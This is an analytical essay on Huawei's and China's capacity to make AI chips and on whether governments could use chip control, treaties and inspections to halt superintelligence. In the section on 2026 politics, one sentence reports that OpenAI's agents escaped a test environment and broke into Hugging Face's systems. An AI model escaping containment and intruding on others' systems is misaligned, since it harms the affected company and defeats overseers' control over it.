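Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips and now depends on SMIC to make most of them. Its flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, from 2022. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

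Most of those 1.5 million chips don't use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About 750,000 use slower memory similar to that in phones, and about 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile exists partly because the United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

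To project Huawei's output after that, Epoch AI starts with an outside estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It then allows for faulty memory, assumes that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of what CXMT makes, and adds a small amount from a second Chinese supplier. Dividing this supply by the memory in each chip gives the number of chips, and multiplying by each chip's speed gives the total computing power. A similar calculation for Nvidia starts from its share of the world's HBM. The gap between the companies is the product of two ratios.

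| Nvidia compared with Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

On this projection, Huawei makes the equivalent of nearly a million H100s in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, that is about double its 2026 share of half a per cent. The 4% figure isn't comparable because it also includes chips with foreign HBM or slower memory.

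The most important assumption is that Huawei has no memory other than the HBM it can get at home, because its output rises in proportion to its memory supply. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its share in 2028 would be about 11%. Chips with slower memory would make less difference. If Huawei made 750,000 of them in 2028, each twice as fast as today's, its share would rise to a little under 2%.

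Huawei's share also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028 will have 256 gigabytes, but early reports said it would have a terabyte. If each chip needed four times as much memory without being any faster, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many, and Huawei's share would be closer to 4%.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire reached similar figures without modelling memory. He calculated that Huawei's share would fall from 4% to 2% even if it made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. He argues for keeping export controls, but he chose numbers that favoured Huawei.

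Forecasts of Chinese output can still miss ways around a shortage. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Their estimate that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was about right, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory and is meant for the part of running a model that depends least on memory speed.

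### Money, memory and new fabs

China is spending heavily to remove these limits. The third round of its national chip fund, the Big Fund, has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its targets. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on fab equipment in China will grow from about $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028. The memory maker YMTC bought roughly half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 controls and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools.

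Chinese companies other than SMIC will also make 7 nm-class chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity for such chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. They also cited reports that fabs they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. But more fabs won't help much while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in short supply. They calculated that with enough HBM, China could have made over five million of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

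Improving its HBM is China's fastest way to catch up, and CXMT can do that without EUV. Memory is easier to make with multiple patterning than processors are, because it repeats the same simple structure. The American company Micron made competitive memory for years with DUV alone. Morgan Stanley thinks CXMT can make HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, the same way. But it estimates that CXMT gets a third as much memory from each wafer as its Western competitors. The bank expects China to supply 70% of its own AI chips by 2030, up from 42% in 2025. That percentage depends on how many chips China buys as well as how many it makes.

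Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which China's HBM production grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at most 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, but half to four-fifths of its output in 2026. China would be about four or five years behind in total output.

In September 2026 Huawei also moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei says each generation will have roughly twice the computing power of the last, so the new chip should about match the H100, five years after the H100's release. Launching earlier won't increase Huawei's supply of memory, so it may have few of these chips to sell at first.

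Better processors will be hard to make with DUV. Huawei's main long-term idea is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits to fit more transistors into each square millimetre. Huawei introduced the method in a phone chip in October 2026 and plans to use it in AI chips from 2030. AI chips are much larger, which makes stacking harder. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized layers work, about half of two-layer stacks that size will work. At the same defect rate, it calculates that only about 1% of stacks the size of the largest AI chips will work. Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers in 2028.

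### More chips and more power

Huawei can also make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's fastest network joins 72 chips in a rack, and any chip can reach any other at full speed. A Huawei system due at the end of 2026 joins 8,192, but distant chips share connections that can become congested. This design suits models made of many separate parts, or "experts", because each chip can hold a few experts and exchange only short messages with the others. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the system handles other work.

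Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, rising to 104,000 by the end of the year. Epoch AI inferred the site's power supply from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then combined that with information about its chips. It puts the site's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

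Horinger uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. A data centre full of actual H100s needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and Nvidia's newer chips are even more efficient. But even at Horinger's rate, all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts, which China can easily supply. Cheap and plentiful electricity will become a real advantage only when China has far more chips to run. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong post, expects this to happen after 2030, when China might have EUV machines and American developers might be short of power.

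Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Other companies may have done better since. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can already handle large training runs.

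### The attempt to copy ASML

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early in 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it hadn't made a working chip. Its main weakness was its optics, because the team had struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. It also contained parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Japan, so it doesn't show that China can make every part itself.

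The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

China is closer to making its own DUV machines. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing them, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) compares those five with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's.

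The AI Futures Project made two estimates of when China will reach commercial production, both based on ASML's history. The industry took 23 years to get from the first commercial EUV research effort, in 1997, to 5 nm chips in 2020. If China started in earnest between 2015 and 2021, at the same pace it would get there between 2038 and 2044. The second estimate is 2037 to 2039, because China's 2025 prototype resembles the test machines ASML had between 2006 and 2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from 5 nm production.

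One company's history is weak evidence, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which design works, can hire people who have built it, and can invest without expecting a profit. AI may also speed up simulation and software development for the machines. But ASML could rely on the world's best suppliers of mirrors and lasers, and on TSMC, Samsung and Intel to test its machines. Chinese suppliers have less experience, and Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy Dutch ones.

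Published dates for EUV and HBM differ partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Forecast or target | Achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, in Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, cited by the AI Futures Project | EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use | By 2030 |
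| UBS, cited by TrendForce | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial 5 nm production with EUV | 2037–2044 |
| Patel and colleagues | HBM3E from CXMT | Likely in 2026 |
| Huawei's plans, as read by Epoch AI | Memory between HBM3E and its successor, HBM4 | End of 2028 |

The early and late EUV dates could all be right, because a working prototype can come long before volume production. ASML had EUV machines in 2006, but they weren't ready for commercial use until 2019. A Chinese prototype could likewise make a working chip in 2030 and still be many years from making chips in volume. China will almost certainly make competitive HBM sooner, though Nvidia's suppliers will have better memory by then. Nvidia's 2026 chips read memory at 22 terabytes a second, compared with 14.4 planned for Huawei's 2028 chip.

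### If the chokepoint lasts five years, or fifteen

If China had commercial EUV machines by about 2031, chipmaking would stay as concentrated as it is now for only a few more years. Anyone who hoped to prevent superintelligence through ASML and TSMC would have to act before then or win China's agreement. A five-year chokepoint is much better evidence that people can delay superintelligence than that they can prevent it. But the chokepoint would still count against the claim that superintelligence is inevitable if a decision made in those years had lasting effects.

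A chokepoint that lasted until about 2041 would leave much more time for such a decision. It would also outlast some of the growth behind premise 1, since spending on training can't keep rising at recent rates beyond the 2030s and ordinary chips will probably approach their energy limit around 2038. But a slowdown at the frontier would also make it easier for China to catch up.

China might be able to build superintelligence even after fifteen years without EUV. Using only Chinese-made HBM, it is projected to produce the equivalent of nearly a million H100s in 2028. Running for a year at 40% of full speed, these chips could do about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly twenty times the estimate for Anthropic's Mythos. In practice, China would divide the chips among many companies and use many of them to run models, and immature software would waste some of their speed. But better methods would keep reducing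 the compute needed. If the requirement fell 1.5-fold a year, it would fall about 440-fold over fifteen years. If it fell threefold a year, the total reduction would be about 14 million-fold. A lack of EUV would stop China only if superintelligence needed far more compute than chips made without it could provide.

DUV machines could be a stronger chokepoint than EUV machines in the short term, because SMIC's advanced production depends on Dutch DUV machines. If the Netherlands and its allies stopped supplying parts and servicing, China might struggle to keep making even 7 nm chips. But this leverage will probably disappear sooner than the leverage over EUV. UBS expects Chinese DUV machines in high-volume production within two to five years, while the AI Futures Project expects commercial 7 nm production on Chinese machines between 2032 and 2038.

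If China succeeds completely, the world will have two supply chains for advanced chips. The second would belong to a few companies that answer to the Chinese government, so it wouldn't put superintelligence within reach of the thousands of builders that premise 3 predicts. But two rival governments could then each continue developing AI without the other, and the strongest version of the inevitability argument requires only two such rivals.

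## Could governments use control of chips to stop superintelligence?

Governments could probably halt frontier training for several years if the United States and China agreed to it and found nearly all the AI chips already in use. Stopping the production of new chips wouldn't be enough, because existing chips could carry out thousands more frontier training runs before they wear out. Any limit would also get harder to enforce each year, as better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

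### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give a detailed argument for governing AI through its hardware. They don't recommend particular policies, but they argue that compute is unusually easy to regulate because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers make it.

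Compute is detectable because large training runs need so much equipment and power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Datasets and algorithms are harder to detect because they can fit on a disk. But a satellite image shows only that a data centre exists, not whether it is training a model, and some data centres could be underground.

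Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. But once someone has published an algorithm or dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also easy to measure. An inspector can count the chips in a building, look up their speed and calculate the largest training run they could complete in a year. There is no comparable unit for ideas or talent. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a regulator can track new chips from the factory. Data are harder to track because they come from millions of sources.

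Sastry and colleagues rate the main ingredients of AI on each property.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements. The first could change if developers learn to train a model across many small sites, because their runs would then be harder to detect.

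A finished model is also hard to detect, because it needs far fewer chips to run than to train and copies spread easily. Controlling chips is therefore far more useful before a dangerous model exists than afterwards, so most proposals for a halt target training.

### What the proposals would limit

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes fairly loose limits. Governments would cap the compute that goes into a model at 10²⁷ FLOP and its running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP a second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. No known training run had reached 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre wrote, but the one for Anthropic's Mythos probably has, if outside estimates are right.

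Aguirre wants the chips to help enforce the caps. Each chip can hold a secret key for signing messages, so a regulator could check its location by timing its signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 150 kilometres away. Chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licences.

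The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, wants a limit a thousand times lower. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have states ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training it would have been illegal.

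The treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to do 10²² FLOP and five years to do 10²⁴. States would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wants governments to control which chips companies make. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) describes a "hardwired" pause, which he developed with a team of 26 researchers. Chipmakers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. A manufacturer could even build an approved model's numbers permanently into the chip, because running a model only reads its numbers, while training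 has to change them. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Krueger's co-authors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday say such a pause could last ten years.

Krueger has also called for the more drastic step of dismantling the advanced chip supply chain. Governments would close the factories, compensate their owners and pay people to hand over unregistered chips.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who must agree | How to check |
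|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; running above 10²⁰ FLOP a second | United States and China, then others | Company reports; security features in chips |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some AI research | United States and China, then nearly all states | Inspectors in data centres; chip tracking; interviews |
| Hardwired pause | Making chips that can train models | United States and China, preferably others | Monitoring of fabs; a register of existing chips |
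| Dismantling | Advanced AI chips and the factories that make them | United States and China, then others | Mutual inspection; buybacks |

The proposals also differ in how fast a country that broke the agreement could resume training. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place, and they acknowledge that a state could seize its chips and resume training quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and factories. The hardwired pause would gradually remove training chips but keep the factories busy, so chipmakers could return to the old designs much sooner than that.

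### The chips that already exist

In a real training run, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, so 100,000 of them do about 4 × 10¹⁹. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, takes about 145 days. That fits Fithian's estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, though those chips were probably faster than H100s.

The world has far more chips than that. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up 3% of the total, which implies a world stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million in 2026, so the stock is probably now above 40 million. A training run like Grok 4's would need only 0.25% of that stock for five months.

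Halting all chip production today would not by itself stop AI training if governments left existing chips alone. More than half of the world's computing power is less than a year old, and companies still pay well to rent H100s, a 2022 design. If 40 million H100-equivalents ran for another five years, they could do about 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, enough for 5,000 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Developers would, however, use much of that capacity to serve customers.

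A halt therefore depends on finding the existing chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds that chips already sold are considerably harder to track than new production. Krueger says his team's analysis suggests that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian points out that expensive equipment leaves records, because businesses that don't declare it lose large tax savings.

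If inspectors missed 0.1% of 40 million H100-equivalents, 40,000 would remain. Someone who owned all of them could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a year. If inspectors missed 1%, the 400,000 left could do it in 36 days. But many owners would have a few chips each, and a secret project would have to gather them without anyone noticing the purchases or the power use.

Past smuggling makes a 99.9% complete count of chips look optimistic. Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 probably make up more than 1.5% of today's stock, and American officials don't know where most of them are. The Chinese government could probably find many of them in its own companies' data centres, so a near-complete count would depend on its willingness to look for them.

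Inspectors would also have to keep watching the chips they found. A hundred thousand H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in seven hours, so yearly visits would be useless. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips. Fithian concedes that the tools for checking that chips aren't training models will need time to become reliable.

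Under the hardwired pause, this monitoring would be temporary because inference-only chips would eventually replace all others. At this year's rate of production, chipmakers could match today's stock of chips in about two years, but they would first have to finish designing the new chips and start mass-producing them.

### Better methods and stored-up progress

The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to match Grok 4 in 145 days if methods kept improving threefold a year, and how many if a shortage of chips slowed that improvement to 1.5-fold a year.

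| Years from now | Threefold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| 5 | 410 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,700 |

Grok 4 isn't superintelligence, but the compute needed for superintelligence would shrink in the same proportion. At the threefold annual rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one within two and a half years to give the same protection. Regulators would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

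They want to restrict research for this reason. Besides steady improvement, they worry about sudden advances on the scale of the transformer and about new kinds of AI that need little compute. They think a ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. But a research ban lacks most of the advantages of controlling chips, since algorithms are hard to detect and easy to copy.

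*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that governments could halt new chip production because so few plants exist, and that nobody could build a secret fab for frontier chips today. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing the report, suggests that each government policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run too small for the policy to control. On this view, a pause is possible now but could become impossible later, depending on how fast methods improve.

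Progress might also build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ended. In most technologies little would build up, because research is the bottleneck. A reader of the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, pointed out in a comment that AI may be different, because compute would keep getting cheaper while training stopped. After five years at recent rates, a dollar would buy about seven times as much compute, and methods would be 243 times as efficient. The first training run after the pause could then use about 1,800 times as much effective compute for the same money.

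This objection is strongest against a pause that stops training but lets companies keep buying ordinary AI chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stopgap pause in which American companies would have to use all their compute to run models. If the pause lasted for years, companies would accumulate an enormous stock of chips ready for training.

Halting the production of training chips would prevent most of that build-up, but researchers could still accumulate ideas. Inference-only chips might help them, because they could keep using approved models to develop better training methods. OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 may have come partly from two years of unused research, which gives some idea of how much a backlog can speed up progress. Governments could reduce the jump by ending the pause gradually.

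### Would rival states keep an agreement?

The most common objection is that China would ignore a ban. In *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) argues that a purely American ban would leave the United States more vulnerable to cyberattacks while companies such as DeepSeek kept improving their models. For a similar reason, President Trump has rejected calls to slow down.

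The hardwired pause assumes only that each government would stop if it could verify that the other had stopped. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the economist Barry Eichengreen, with Fithian and Holliday, compares this to a repeated game, in which a player that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later.

In the standard version, each country gets R for every year in which both hold back and P for every year in which both race. A country that cheats alone gets T for one year, after which both race for good. If a country values next year d times as much as this year, holding back is the better choice when

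d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, a country has to value next year at least half as much as this one for cooperation to hold. If T, the payoff from cheating, is 100 instead, it has to value next year at least about 96% as much. Better monitoring lowers T, because a country that is caught early gains little from cheating.

The comparison fails if a country can gain a permanent advantage by cheating once. A country that secretly built superintelligence might do this, leaving its rival no later chance to retaliate. Inspectors would therefore have to discover a violation before the violator finished. They would have about five months to discover a training run like Grok 4's if the violator used 100,000 H100s, but only two weeks if it used a million.

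If China refused to take part, the United States could slow down for a while but probably couldn't stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful, concluding that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods.

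If a country refused, the other states would also have to decide how far they were willing to go. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions but let states escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. That threat might work against a small country, but against China or the United States it could start the kind of war that an agreement was supposed to prevent.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

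Proposals for a halt often borrow from nuclear agreements. A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, took some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, because both are scarce and very hard to make. He thinks chips are easier to control, since engineers can build locks into them.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* counts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a failure. Five recognised states had the bomb when it was ratified, and four more have acquired it since. The article mostly credits American promises of protection with stopping other countries, and warns that South Korea and Japan could build bombs if they lost faith in those promises.

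The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to restrain determined outsiders. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and Israel probably had its first bombs before it took effect. North Korea joined and later left. The treaty's record is still better than these cases suggest, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than are able to build them. Nobody can say how much of that is due to the treaty and how much to American protection.

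Even a record that good might not be enough to stop superintelligence. The world has so far survived four additional nuclear powers, but if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, even one superintelligence would be too many. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the leading powers keep their weapons, while a halt would require the United States and China to give up something both are racing to build.

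Senator Bernie Sanders cites a closer precedent, the nuclear arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Their 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. But both sides kept thousands of other warheads, so neither had to rely on the treaty for its survival.

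The 2015 agreement with Iran is the best model for the technical side. It aimed to keep Iran's "breakout time", the time needed to make enough material for a bomb, at about a year or more, so that others could react. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, proposes the same design for AI and argues that the Iran deal broke down for political reasons largely unrelated to the design. That is a fair defence of the inspections, but the United States left the deal after three years, and a pause on AI might have to survive decades of changing governments.

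Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro warn that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Fithian thinks a frontier run would be hard to hide, and compares it to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection rather than just the Mona Lisa. How hard a run is to hide depends on its size. A hundred thousand H100s need about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, but 410 of them need only about as much as a large supermarket.

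### Who would hold the power, and what would people lose?

A government powerful enough to enforce a halt could abuse that power. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* finds Krueger's proposals troubling for this reason. Sastry and colleagues also list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. They recommend exempting small amounts of compute and regularly reviewing which technologies need control.

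Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but they think the alternative is worse. If one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong for rules that cover only large data centres, weaker for restrictions on research, and weaker still if better methods eventually force regulators to look inside people's homes.

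A halt could also entrench today's leading AI companies. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines. Krueger and his colleagues reply that everyone could keep using existing models, and more cheaply, because makers of specialised chips would no longer have to worry that a new model would soon make their chips obsolete. They would also allow internationally supervised sites where scientists could train models openly. Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

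These exceptions would preserve much of what AI already does, but not what better general models might do. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends mainly on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million, and expects superintelligence to cure most diseases, could reasonably conclude that a long halt would cause more deaths than it prevented.

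### Political support in 2026

Support for slowing AI grew quickly in 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and developers pause together, although earlier that year it had weakened its own promise to stop dangerous work. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Thousands of AI company employees later asked Washington to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

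In September, Dario Amodei called on companies, including his own, to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. He made the appeal after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests he may have wanted to pre-empt stricter government regulation. Amodei asked for outside reviewers, common safety standards and international agreements, not an end to chip production.

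The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Companies that fear such suits have a reason to wait for a government to order a slowdown.

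Voters were more hostile to the industry than many politicians expected. Krueger reports that they sided against it on 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres in November. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate halt to data centre construction. Krueger concludes that voters want a pause on AI itself, and says polls show support for one across party lines.

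The ballot results are weaker evidence than the polls, because people can vote against a data centre out of fear of higher electricity bills. Local bans also don't restrict chip production, and a developer can build in another county or country. Krueger, who founded a non-profit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, agrees that stopping data centres isn't enough.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, introducing a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. In November, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a California court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The suit relies on state law against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings about the danger.

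None of this amounts to an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of a pause but could change within months if cyberattacks crippled important infrastructure. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. But waiting for such a change would make a pause harder to enforce. If methods keep improving threefold a year, then after a two-year delay inspectors would have to be able to detect groups of chips one-ninth as large.
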